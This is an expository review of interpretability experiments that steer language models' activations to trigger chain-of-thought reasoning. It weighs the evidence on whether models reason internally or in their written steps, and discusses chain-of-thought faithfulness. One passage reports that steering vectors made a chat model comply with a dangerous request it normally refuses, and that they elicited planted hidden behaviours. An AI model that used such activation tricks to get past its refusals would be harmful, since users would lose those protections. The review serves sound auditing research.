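# Can an internal vector switch on chain-of-thought reasoning? The steering experiments and what they show about where a model reasons

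## The question and the tools used to test it

Large language models are programs that continue text one piece at a time. They often answer multi-step problems better if they write the steps before the answer, and people usually get them to do this by asking in the prompt. Since 2024, researchers have produced the same behaviour without asking, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. These experiments belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. They bear on the open question of how much of a model's reasoning happens in the text it writes and how much happens internally.

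*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows two replies from a language model to a school arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model is asked how many are left. Both prompts put a solved problem about tennis balls before this one. When the tennis-ball solution was only a number, the model gave a direct answer, meaning a result with no written steps, and wrongly answered 27. When the solution included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. These intermediate steps are a chain of thought.

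### Why written steps help

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples of this kind and put them before each question. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models did not improve, and generally wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. A 420-million-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 2.6% to 0.4%. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on the same problems from 10.4% to 40.7%.

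Those results are dated, but language models still generate text in the same way. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One pass through the network turns all the text so far into a score for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Kojima and colleagues made this loop explicit by running the model a second time on the question and the model's own reasoning, followed by the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

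To answer the apple problem directly, then, the model has to get the number from processing the question alone, and there are formal limits on what a single pass can compute. If it writes out the steps, the 3 is already in the text when it gets to the addition, so a later pass can use it without working it out again. Each written token also adds another pass through the whole network.

Written steps supply extra passes and stored results, and Wei and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two. On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA model scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4% when the examples taught it to write a row of dots before the answer, as many as the characters in the equation it needed, and 6.1% when they put the reasoning after the answer. Neither extra passes alone nor steps written too late to inform the answer helped this model. This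 suggests that the content of the steps is the likeliest source of the improvement, but the evidence comes from one weak model that nobody had trained to use dots, so it does not settle what a model could learn to do.

### Activations and the residual stream

The steering experiments intervene inside the forward pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers; GPT-3 has 96. The standard description of how the layers connect comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For each token, the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back in. The running total is called the residual stream. It may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

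Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. This is how a 3 written one line earlier reaches the pass that produces the 9. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. It depends on the question, the instructions and every token the model has already written. Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. A researcher can add a vector to the stream at a middle layer in the same way, and it stays there unless a later layer removes it. A single addition can therefore affect all the later layers and, through attention, the tokens that follow.

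### The mean-difference vector

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the activations during a run to change behaviour, with the model's weights left alone. The simplest recipe for making one is a subtraction. Take a few hundred questions and run the model on each of them twice, once with a prompt that asks for steps and once with a prompt that demands the answer at once. Record the activations at one layer, average them under each condition, and subtract:

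v = mean(step-by-step) − mean(direct)

This is a mean-difference vector. To use it, run the model on a new question with no request for steps and replace the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + c·v

where c sets the strength.

Suppose activations had only three entries. If the step-by-step mean is (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the direct mean is (0.5, 0.5, 1.5), then v = (1.5, 0, −0.5). The means have the same second entry, so adding v doesn't change that entry. With c = 2, an activation of (0.4, 0.6, 1.4) becomes (3.4, 0.6, 0.4), whose first entry is well above the step-by-step mean of 2.0.

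The recipe does not specify the token positions at which to measure activations. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, made one of the early vectors of this kind by averaging over token positions, and their activations depend on the text the model generated. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, built a mean-difference vector from only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The choice matters because an average over replies full of "first", "therefore" and equations captures the wording of those replies as well as whatever produced them. Measuring at the end of the prompt avoids this, though the average still picks up the wording of the two instructions.

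Strength is the other difficult choice. In the toy case, the added vector 2v has a length of about 3.2, twice that of the activation it is added to. Steering too strongly or for too long breaks the text. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) shows a steered model that repeats "Since Since Since". To prevent this, Xie starts with a strength of 400 or 600, depending on the model, and reduces it with each token until it reaches about 1 after eight or nine tokens. Xie also typically rescales each steered activation to its original length. In the toy case, rescaling would turn (3.4, 0.6, 0.4) into roughly (1.54, 0.27, 0.18), shrinking the second entry even though v doesn't affect it. Other experimenters add the vector only once, on the prompt or at the first token of the reply, and then let the model continue without steering.

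### Sparse autoencoders

A mean-difference vector combines everything that differed between the two conditions, relevant or not, and doesn't show which part caused the effect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to break activations into parts. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, and it has two halves.

The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of strengths, z = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e). Here W_e and b_e are numbers that training sets, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list, ĥ = W_d·z + b_d. In other words it adds up the columns of W_d, each multiplied by its strength in z. One such column, together with its strength at each token, is a feature: a direction in activation space that is more or less present at a given moment. Training makes the following quantity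 as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the strengths)

The left term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The right term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the network could spread every activation over thousands of features, and no single feature would mean much.

The penalty shrinks the strengths of features and removes faint ones. For example, if the directions in the dictionary are at right angles to one another and λ is 0.4, the best strength for each feature is its true size minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative, so a component of size 1.0 is reduced to 0.8 and one of size 0.1 disappears. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest K strengths, which has much the same effect on faint components. A behaviour spread thinly over many directions can therefore vanish from the description while one strong, regular ingredient of it remains.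 *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bases an objection on this point, because the regular ingredient may be no more than a recurring word such as "wait".

To look for features connected with written steps, He and colleagues compared each feature's mean strength under the two kinds of prompt and kept those with the largest differences. They then tested the candidates one at a time on training questions. A simple way to steer with a feature is to add its column of W_d to the activation, in place of v. He and colleagues instead raised the feature's strength inside the SAE, decoded both the raised and the original version, and added only the difference to h. They did this because an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, so replacing h with ĥ would have added its errors to the run.

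### The test sets

Five sets of problems recur in these experiments.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that need several arithmetic operations and have a short numerical answer.
- MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions; steering work such as *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) often uses a selection of 500 of them, MATH-500.
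- BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of tasks on which earlier models did badly, among them logic puzzles about the order of three objects.
- GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, with four options each, so that guessing gets about 25%.
- AIME is an American invitational contest for strong secondary-school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

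The score on all five normally depends only on the final answer, so a rise in accuracy is not evidence that the steps were sound or that the model used them. The models are also mostly small, because steering requires access to the activations and therefore models with public weights.

### Three claims

Published results on steering often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The trigger claim is that an internal change alone can make a model write out reasoning steps. The mode claim is that reasoning is a distinct internal state that prompts and vectors both switch on. The location claim is that the model reaches its answer through its activations, not through the steps it writes.

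He and colleagues motivate their experiments with the mode claim. They argue that if reasoning corresponds to an internal computational state, it should in principle be possible to activate that state by means other than a prompt. That seems right, but a successful trigger would not establish the mode claim, because more mundane explanations also predict it. A vector that merely made "Let" or "First" more likely as the opening word would also produce steps, since a model that has begun a worked solution tends to continue it. So Ma and colleagues require more than a difference between two conditions to call something a reasoning feature. The feature must be strongly active on text that involves reasoning and much less active elsewhere. It must also stay inactive when stock phrases such as "therefore" appear in text without reasoning, and stay active when a paraphrase changes the words but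 keeps the logic. This standard is strict, and a defender of the mode claim could reply that the state need not correspond to any single feature. But some test of this sort is necessary to distinguish a reasoning mode from a style of writing.

The gap between the trigger claim and the location claim is wider. In the apples example, a vector might turn the wrong 27 into a correct 9 with its working, and two different processes could produce that same transcript. The vector may only have changed the first token from "27" to "The". The model would then have written that 23 − 20 = 3, later passes would have used the 3, and the answer would be right because of the written text. Or the vector may have put the model into a state in which its activations had already arrived at 9, and the working would be a report written after the fact.

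Real results have the same ambiguity. When He and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, with one SAE feature at the first token of the reply, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, and its average reply grew from 17 tokens to 83. Each added token gave the model another forward pass and a possible place to store a result. This is good evidence that an internal change can set off written steps, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

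The distinction matters in practice because people read chains of thought to learn how a model reached its answer. This works only to the extent that the chain is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect what produced the answer. The trigger claim could be true without making the chain any less faithful, since steps that a vector triggers may carry the computation just as well as steps that a prompt requests. The location claim, if true, would undermine this use of the chain, but it may hold for only some tasks. A model might do a one-step sum in its activations and still depend on the text for a five-step one.

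The earlier result on placing the reasoning after the answer counts somewhat against the location claim, at least for LaMDA on GSM8K. If the model had been reasoning in its activations anyway, the order should have mattered little. A defender of the claim could reply that answer-first examples never switched on the right internal state, and a prompting experiment cannot rule that out.

### The controls each claim needs

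Testing the trigger claim first requires an unprompted baseline, in which the model gets the question alone, with no request for steps, no ban on them and no vector. Many instruction-tuned models write steps anyway. Xie left one such model out of the mathematics tests for this reason, and Zhang and Viteri print an unsteered reply that already has numbered steps. The baseline matters even more for a mean-difference vector, because v subtracts the average activation under a prompt that forbids elaboration. Adding v to a model under such a prompt may do little more than cancel the ban. The steps would then return because the model writes them by default, not because v switched on reasoning.

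Testing the trigger claim also requires a random vector of equal size, to check that the effect comes from this vector and not from interference in general. In the toy case, 2v is (3, 0, −1), and (0, 1, 3) has the same length. If adding (0, 1, 3) also makes the model write out steps, the direction of v doesn't explain the effect, and any disturbance that keeps the model from giving a short reply would be enough. A fair comparison uses many random vectors at the same layer and the same tokens. It should also include the same search for a good strength c for the random vectors, since researchers usually tune c for the vector they hope will work.

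The most direct control for the mode claim tests whether the vector merely chooses the reply's opening word. The experimenter writes that word and lets the model continue unsteered. Results from 2022 suggested that an opening word could have a large effect. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, Kojima and colleagues got 78.7% with their full sentence, 77.3% with the single word "First," in its place, and 17.7% with neither. "Abrakadabra!" got 15.5%, so the choice of word matters. Xie, who steered with a reasoning feature, concludes that the effect resembles that of appending a guiding token. If a forced word works as well as the vector, there is no need to suppose that the vector did more than choose the word.

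Suppression tests the mode claim in reverse. The experimenter asks for steps in the prompt and subtracts the vector, or the feature, from the activations while the model replies. If prompts and vectors work through the same internal state, this should remove the trigger, and the model should go back to bare answers despite the request. If the model instead writes just as much as before but gets the sums wrong, the subtraction may only have damaged it. The experimenter can check this by removing a random direction of the same size and seeing whether accuracy falls as much.

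Testing the location claim requires an experiment in which the model must answer without written steps, both with and without steering. If steering raises accuracy while the reply stays a bare answer, the gain must come from the activations, because the model has written no reasoning. He and colleagues report a result close to this, though they don't present it as a test. Their mean-difference vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the three-object puzzles in BBH from 50.8% to 56.0%, and the replies stayed three tokens long. The reported percentages fit a set of 250 puzzles, which would make the gain 13 more correct answers, few enough that it could be chance. Of the two other models compared, one solved one more puzzle and the other showed no gain. On GSM8K, the same vector raised the same Llama model's accuracy from 24.5% to 68.4%, but the replies grew from 17 tokens to 88.

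## The first chain-of-thought vectors

One of the earliest vectors to make a model write out steps came from a search for behaviours that a model is capable of but doesn't normally show. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes this search, which didn't specify the behaviours in advance. Andrew Mack, mentored by Alex Turner, ran the experiments with auditing in mind. When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or they wrote the wrong prompt. Chain of thought is Mack's standard example of an ability that appeared only with the right prompt, so he asked whether someone who had never heard of such prompts could have discovered it by changing activations.

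### A search that names no behaviour

A mean-difference vector requires examples with and without the behaviour, so whoever makes one has to know the behaviour already. Mack needs only a prompt. He looks for a vector v of fixed length R that, when he adds it to the residual stream at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In his illustration the early layer is 6 and the later one is 10. For a single prompt, and leaving out an exponent that only affects how smoothly the search runs, the problem is

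maximise Σ_t ‖h_t(v) − h_t(0)‖^p, subject to ‖v‖ = R

Here h_t(v) is the later activation for token t with v added, and h_t(0) is the same activation without it. A larger p concentrates the change on a few tokens. The formula has no term that refers to reasoning or favors one kind of change over another.

Suppose activations had two entries, and the layers between the early layer and the later one turned (x, y) into (5x, 0.1y). Adding (0, 1) at the early layer would shift the later activation by 0.1, and adding (1, 0) would shift it by 5. The search starts from a random vector and gradually adjusts it to increase the shift, so it would end at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on the start. A real model has many more vectors where the search can end. Mack therefore repeats the search from different random starts, often requiring the vectors to be at right angles to one another, and reads what the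 model writes with each one added.

Mack argues that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, it probably overlaps with directions that later layers use, which he calls structurally important. In his experience, adding a random vector as long as one of his trained ones usually just rephrases the model's normal reply, if it changes the reply at all. The residual stream has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a random vector barely overlaps with the ones that later layers use.

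The weak point is that a large change could also mean the model has broken down. If R is too large, the model writes gibberish, and if it is too small, nothing happens. Mack reports that most of his examples had a range of R in between where the replies were both fluent and different. He offers the explanation as a hypothesis and doesn't test it extensively.

### The arithmetic vector

The chain-of-thought experiment used Qwen-1.8B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba. The prompt began with a solved example, which asked for a·b given a = 6 + 2 and b = 3 + 7 and gave only the answer, 80. It then posed the same question with a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. The example encourages the model to answer directly, and when the numbers vary, it gets only 11% of such problems right. Mack trained 32 vectors on this one prompt, and seven of them made the model write out steps. With one of the seven, the model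 solved 63% of the other problems.

On the training prompt, the model with this vector first wrote 80, which is wrong and is also the answer to the solved example. It then wrote a line asking for an explanation, worked out that a is 11 and b is 9, and got 99. On another problem, with 8 + 2 and 9 + 1, it wrote the steps first and got 100.

The reply that starts with 80 has some bearing on the claim about where the model reasons. The vector was already active when the model gave this immediate answer, which was wrong, and the model reached the right answer only after writing 11 and 9. We would expect this if the vector helped by getting the model to write out the steps. But this is only one reply, and the model may simply have copied the 80.

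Mack counted a reply as correct if it gave the right product anywhere in one of three phrasings, such as "answer is 99" or "11 * 9 = 99". The reply above passes despite the 80, and longer replies have more chances to pass. This lenient scoring probably explains little of the 52-point gap, since a model is unlikely to write the right product by accident.

The 11% baseline is a bigger concern because the prompt's example gives an answer without steps, and the vector may only have stopped the model from imitating it. Mack gives no accuracy for the same problems with a prompt that asks for steps, or with random vectors. His search provides a rough substitute for the random vectors. He selected all 32 trained vectors for a large effect, but 25 of them did not produce steps, so not every strong disturbance produces them. He also doesn't report how similar the seven successful vectors are to one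 another. If reasoning were a single internal state, one might expect them to push the activations in much the same way.

A variant of the method shows that a model can explain its answer and still work it out incorrectly. Mack replaced the fixed vector with a small trained change to one layer's weights, which lets the added vector differ from token to token. One such change made the model explain its answers in Portuguese. Given a = 8 + 2 and b = 9 + 1, it explained that a·b means 8 + 9, which is 17.

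The search had mixed results as an auditing tool. Mack trained 32 vectors on a larger chat model, Qwen-14B-Chat, using a request for dangerous instructions that the model normally refuses. Most only reworded the refusal, but two led the model to comply. He also planted hidden behaviours in small models, such as saying they loved cheese whenever a was 0 + 0. Of 100 vectors trained on an innocent prompt, between one and three brought out each planted behaviour.

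The search failed on a subtler hidden behaviour, in which the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought but multiplied one pair of numbers when it should have added them. Mack considers this closer to the hidden behaviours that matter most. A person reading chains of thought would also miss this kind most easily. The method seems to work best for behaviours that change the look of the whole reply, such as writing out steps.

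### A vector made from two instructions

Zhang and Viteri, who presented their results at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, wanted a vector that would make a model reason step by step. They built their mean-difference vector by running two prompts on the same 297 questions. One prompt began "Answer the question thinking step by step" and the other "Answer the question immediately, without any elaboration". Of the questions, 100 came from GSM8K, 125 from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects) and 72 from a light version of the BIG-Bench collection.

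They tried two ways of adding the vector. Single injection adds it once, while the model processes the prompt, and continuous injection adds it at every generated token. The repeated additions have to be much weaker. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, they settled on layer 16 with a strength of 20 for single injection and layer 13 with a strength of 1 for continuous injection. For Mistral 7B Instruct, they used layer 15 with a strength of 10 for single injection and layer 10 with a strength of 0.5 for continuous injection.

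The baseline was the same models prompted to think step by step. ARC here is a set of school science questions, and the SAT column gives results for the mathematics section of the American college entrance test.

| Model and condition | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, step-by-step prompt | 73.9 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 69.8 |
| Llama, single injection | 79.2 | 64.2 | 81.2 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
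| Llama, continuous injection | 78.3 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Mistral, step-by-step prompt | 50.7 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| Mistral, single injection | 51.4 | 48.2 | 66.6 | 38.7 | 51.2 |
| Mistral, continuous injection | 48.2 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 51.4 |

Steering beats prompting by one or two points on average, but the gain comes from different tests in each model. With single injection, about three quarters of Llama's gain comes from GSM8K. Mistral's gain comes from ARC, and it does worse on MMLU and the SAT than with the prompt. Zhang and Viteri write that steering beats prompting on all four tests for Mistral, but this is true only if one takes the better injection method for each test. Some of the differences also amount to very few questions. The SAT percentages are consistent with a set of 220 questions, so Llama's gain there with continuous injection would be eight questions.

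The steered models had a further advantage. Zhang and Viteri searched for a good layer and strength for the vector, but they don't describe a similar search for the prompt's wording. They also don't say which questions they used to choose the settings. The average gain was below two points, so this advantage could be enough to explain it.

A more serious problem is that the table has no scores for the models given the question alone, the prompt that demands an immediate answer, or a random vector. All the scores come from models that were either told to think step by step or steered, so they show that the vector can replace the instruction without much loss, but not that either was needed. If these two instruction-tuned models write steps by default, as many do, a vector with no effect would also have matched the prompt. A later study by He and colleagues tested a mean-difference vector against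 a direct-answer baseline and found a large effect.

### The basketball problem

Zhang and Viteri print one example that can be checked more closely. Four schools each send a girls' basketball team and a boys' basketball team to a tournament, each team has five players and a coach, and the question is how many people the schools send. Each school sends two teams of six, or 12 people, so the four schools send 48.

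Without steering, Mistral began with a numbered list that counted 6 people on the girls' team (5 players plus 1 coach) and 6 on the boys' team. It then multiplied the four schools by 6 and answered 24. With steering, it wrote the same list, then stated a formula, the number of schools times the combined size of the girls' and boys' teams. It filled in 4 × (6 + 6) and got 48.

The unsteered reply is already a chain of thought. It breaks the problem down correctly but at the end counts one team per school instead of two. So the vector did not start the reasoning here. The difference is in the last calculation, which the steered reply spells out. With both sixes written out, the model added them.

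The vector may have made the model more explicit in general. That would be a real and useful effect, but only on how fully the model writes out steps it was going to write anyway. It is also possible that the vector merely disturbed the reply enough to change it, and that many random vectors would have corrected this mistake while introducing others elsewhere. A single example can't decide between these explanations, though the missing random-vector row would have helped.

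### Vectors measured at the answer

Zhang and Viteri averaged activations over the whole reply, while Wu, Cai and colleagues, in *CoT Vectors* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), record them at the answer's tokens. They give the model a question, a worked solution and the answer, then repeat the run without the solution and take the difference between the two sets of activations. The answer's tokens are identical in both runs, so the difference reflects what came before them.

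The justification comes from how attention works. Let o be the output of one attention head at an answer token when it can draw only on the question and the answer. Let s be its output when it can draw only on the worked steps, and let μ be the share of its total attention that the steps receive when everything is present. The output is then exactly

o + μ·(s − o)

If o is 2, s is 7 and μ is 0.4, the output is 4. The steps therefore shift the head's output from what it would have been without them, and Wu and colleagues propose storing this shift and adding it when the model works on new problems.

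The identity holds for one head and one problem, but s is hard to reuse on new problems because it carries numbers specific to its own, such as the 3 apples that remain after lunch in the cafeteria example. Averaging over thousands of problems should cancel out these numbers and leave only what worked solutions have in common. Wu and colleagues suppose that this is a shared reasoning strategy. It may be, but the averaged vector can't supply the intermediate results of a new problem.

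All the steered runs also included the instruction "Please reason step by step" in the prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether a vector improves reasoning that the prompt has already requested, not whether a vector can switch reasoning on. The improvements were modest. Average accuracy across GSM8K, an easy and a hard half of MATH, and a harder version of MMLU rose from 56.4% to 58.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 54.6% to 55.8% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

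Those figures are for the best layer on each test. Across all layers, the average score with the vector was below the baseline. Each test had 1,000 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With dozens of layers to choose from, a useless vector could easily score a point above the baseline at one of them, so the Llama result is weak evidence of any benefit.

The vector tends to help in the early and late layers and hurt in the middle, so accuracy plotted against depth forms a rough U. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 74.6% without a vector, 78.2% with the vector from layer 6, and 66.3% with the one from layer 14. Wu and colleagues then swapped the layers where they added these two vectors. The layer-6 vector gave 75.3% at layer 14, and the layer-14 vector gave 63.8% at layer 6. This suggests that the drop in accuracy comes mainly from the middle-layer vector itself rather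 than from where it is added.

In their interpretation, early layers encode the problem, middle layers do the reasoning, and late layers turn the result into words. Because reasoning differs from problem to problem, the middle layers would have no common shift for an average to capture. In support, they find that activations vary along many more dimensions in the middle layers than in the early or late layers.

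The curve is too jagged to be strong evidence for this. The vector from layer 15 raised accuracy to 77.6%, though the one from layer 14 was harmful. The best layer also varied between tests, with "basically no regularity". Zhang and Viteri's search over layers had selected the middle of the network for both of their models. The two results are compatible if the vectors capture different things. An average over whole replies may capture the tendency to write steps, which middle layers could represent similarly for every problem. A difference measured at the answer captures the effects of having read the steps, which depend on the problem.

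Wu and colleagues also trained a vector. The model receives only the question and the answer, with the vector added, and training adjusts the vector until the activations at the answer resemble those from a run that included the worked steps. A second term in the objective rewards predicting the right answer. The trained vector worked better, especially for Qwen on GSM8K, where accuracy reached 83.5% with a vector of about 3,600 numbers at the first layer. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, reached 79.0% with 10 million numbers. For Llama, the average gain was still only 1.6 points. Others have since trained vectors on task reward instead.

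The vector is trained to stand in for missing reasoning steps, which comes close to the location claim. But Wu and colleagues used the step-by-step prompt in every evaluation, so they never tested the trained vector on direct answers. Some of the gain may come simply from breaking loops. In one of their examples, the unsteered model keeps counting the same bids until the vector is added. In another, the unsteered model is right and the vectors introduce mistakes.

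### Pushing base models towards steps

In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) use base models and a prompt containing only the question and the word "Answer:". They therefore have a baseline without chain-of-thought prompting, which Zhang and Viteri lack.

They don't use a fixed vector. They first train a classifier, a small network that reads an activation h and estimates the probability f(h) that it comes from a reply with written steps. The training texts were replies by the base model Mistral-7B to GSM8K problems, which an OpenAI model had sorted into replies with steps and replies without. While the steered model processes the prompt, and again before each new token, the classifier checks its activations. If the probability is below 0.5, the method moves the activation from its original value h₀ to increase

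log f(h) − λ·½‖h − h₀‖²

The left term pushes the activation towards step-by-step replies. The right term pulls it back towards its starting point to keep the text fluent. The search adds a little random noise and stops when the probability reaches 0.9 or after 200 rounds.

To see what λ does, suppose an activation were a single number h and the classifier's probability were f(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). Starting from h = −2, where the probability is 0.12, the push is 1 − f(h) and the pull is λ·(h + 2). With λ at 0.01, the value Wang and colleagues use, the push still exceeds the pull when the probability reaches 0.9, at h ≈ 2.2, so the search succeeds. With λ at 0.1, the two balance at h ≈ 0.9, and the probability stalls at 0.71.

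The accuracies below are percentages on GSM8K and on the simpler arithmetic set MultiArith.

| Base model | Test set | Unsteered | Mean-difference vector | Optimised activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 11.3 | 13.4 | 17.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MultiArith | 15.6 | 17.9 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-7B | GSM8K | 21.6 | 23.6 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-7B | MultiArith | 30.6 | 35.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | GSM8K | 49.3 | 50.6 | 51.3 |
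| Qwen1.5-4B | MultiArith | 89.0 | 88.7 | 91.7 |
| Phi-1.5 | GSM8K | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Phi-1.5 | MultiArith | 7.8 | 10.5 | 16.7 |

For Mistral on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues report 17.24% in their main comparison and 18.24% elsewhere for the same settings. The optimised activations beat the mean-difference vector in every row, but the vector was at a disadvantage because its strength was fixed at 1, whereas Zhang and Viteri's tuned strengths ranged from 0.5 to 20. Wang and colleagues did vary the strength of a related vector, made from a simpler classifier, and their method still beat it. They did not compare their method with a random direction or with a prompt that asks for steps.

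Wang and colleagues report that steering lengthened Mistral's average reply on GSM8K from 16 tokens to 68. Many replies still contained little reasoning. GPT-4o scored each one from 0 for a bare answer to 1 for a full chain of thought, with 0.5 for a single equation like 48 + 24 = 72, and the steered replies averaged 0.25. Steering can therefore trigger chain-of-thought reasoning here, but it often fails or works only in part. The classifier may also respond to more than the presence of steps, because according to the main description of its training data, the examples with steps also had correct solutions and the others included irrelevant text.

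Wang and colleagues' examples from Mistral suggest why steps help. In each, the unsteered model gives an intermediate result as its answer, while the steered model completes the calculation. In one, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 guests, at $2 a bag. Unsteered, the model answers $12. Steered, it writes that 16 × 0.75 = 12 and 12 × 2 = 24, and answers $24. In another, 20 adult dinosaurs eat 10 pounds of potato salad each and 5 children eat half as much each. The direct answer is 200 pounds, which is only the adults' share, and the steered model adds the children's 25 pounds to get 225. In a third, ten gallons of petrol cost $3 each, with 20 cents back per gallon. The direct answer is $30, and the steered model subtracts the $2 discount to get $28.

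Each of the wrong direct answers is a correct intermediate result. The model seems to have done part of the calculation before writing anything and then given that result as the answer. With steering, the model writes the same number and continues from it. If this pattern were general, it would count against the location claim for problems of this size, because the model would be relying on the written step to continue the calculation. Three examples that the researchers selected to illustrate their method can't show how general the pattern is.

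## Whether one opening word does the same work

A reply that works through a problem rarely opens with the same word as a bare answer, so a vector that triggers written steps has to change the first word too. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that steering made "Let" the most likely opening word. Changing that word may be all the vector needs to do. Xie tested this by writing an opening word into the answer and letting the model continue without steering.

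### Steering against a single word

Xie used two Google base models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Xie made the mean-difference vector from runs on word problems with and without eight worked examples in the prompt. To find SAE features, Xie listed the most active ones at the last token of the prompt and discarded any that were also among the most active without the examples. A language model had written the labels for the remaining features, and they were a poor guide. In Gemma-2-9B, the most active feature had a label about automotive diagnostics, but Xie got better results from a less active one labeled as relating to scientific algorithms.

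Constant steering probably produced "Since Since Since" because the vector makes "Since" the most probable next word, which is useful at the start of a reply and ruinous everywhere else. A lower constant strength kept some of the accuracy but still did poorly. The fading strength that Xie used instead follows this formula:

c_t = c / (1 + 0.5·t)^k

Here t is the number of tokens the model has already written. With c = 400 and k = 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, 119 for the second, 50 for the third and 26 for the fourth. Slower decay, with k at 1 or 2, gave worse results. So the steering worked best when nearly all of it fell on the first few tokens, as one would expect if it mainly determined how the reply opens.

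Xie noticed that the mean-difference vector consistently made Gemma-2-2B open its answers with "If" and Gemma-2-9B with "First". Xie then gave the unsteered models the same questions, with those words already placed at the start of the answer. The corresponding words for the SAE features are "Since" and "to". The table gives percentages on GSM8K.

| Model and condition | Raw accuracy | Filtered accuracy |
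|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, question alone | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, written instruction | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, "If" | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, mean-difference vector | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, "Since" | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE feature | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, eight worked examples | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, question alone | 22.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, written instruction | 42.8 | 44.4 |
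| Gemma-2-9B, "First" | 53.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mean-difference vector | 53.4 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, "to" | 48.7 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAE feature | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, eight worked examples | 69.6 | 69.7 |

Raw accuracy takes the last number in the reply as the answer. Filtered accuracy counts a reply as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. Xie uses filtered accuracy because a model may solve a problem and then mention another number. For example, a reply may correctly find that Peter can afford 12 lots of 5 apples but end with the 5. However, filtered accuracy, like Mack's lenient scoring, favours long replies. It adds up to five points to the scores for steered and word-started replies, but almost nothing to those for the question alone or the worked examples.

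Three of the four vectors score within a percentage point of their matching opening words. On filtered accuracy, these three vectors lead by six to eight of the 1,319 questions, which is well within chance. On raw accuracy, "First" leads its vector by seven questions. In the fourth pair, "If" beats the mean-difference vector by more than three points. Xie tried several decay rates, and the best one for GSM8K scores 52.16%, exactly the score in the main results. This suggests that Xie chose the rate and measured the final accuracy on the same questions, so any bias from tuning should favour the vectors.

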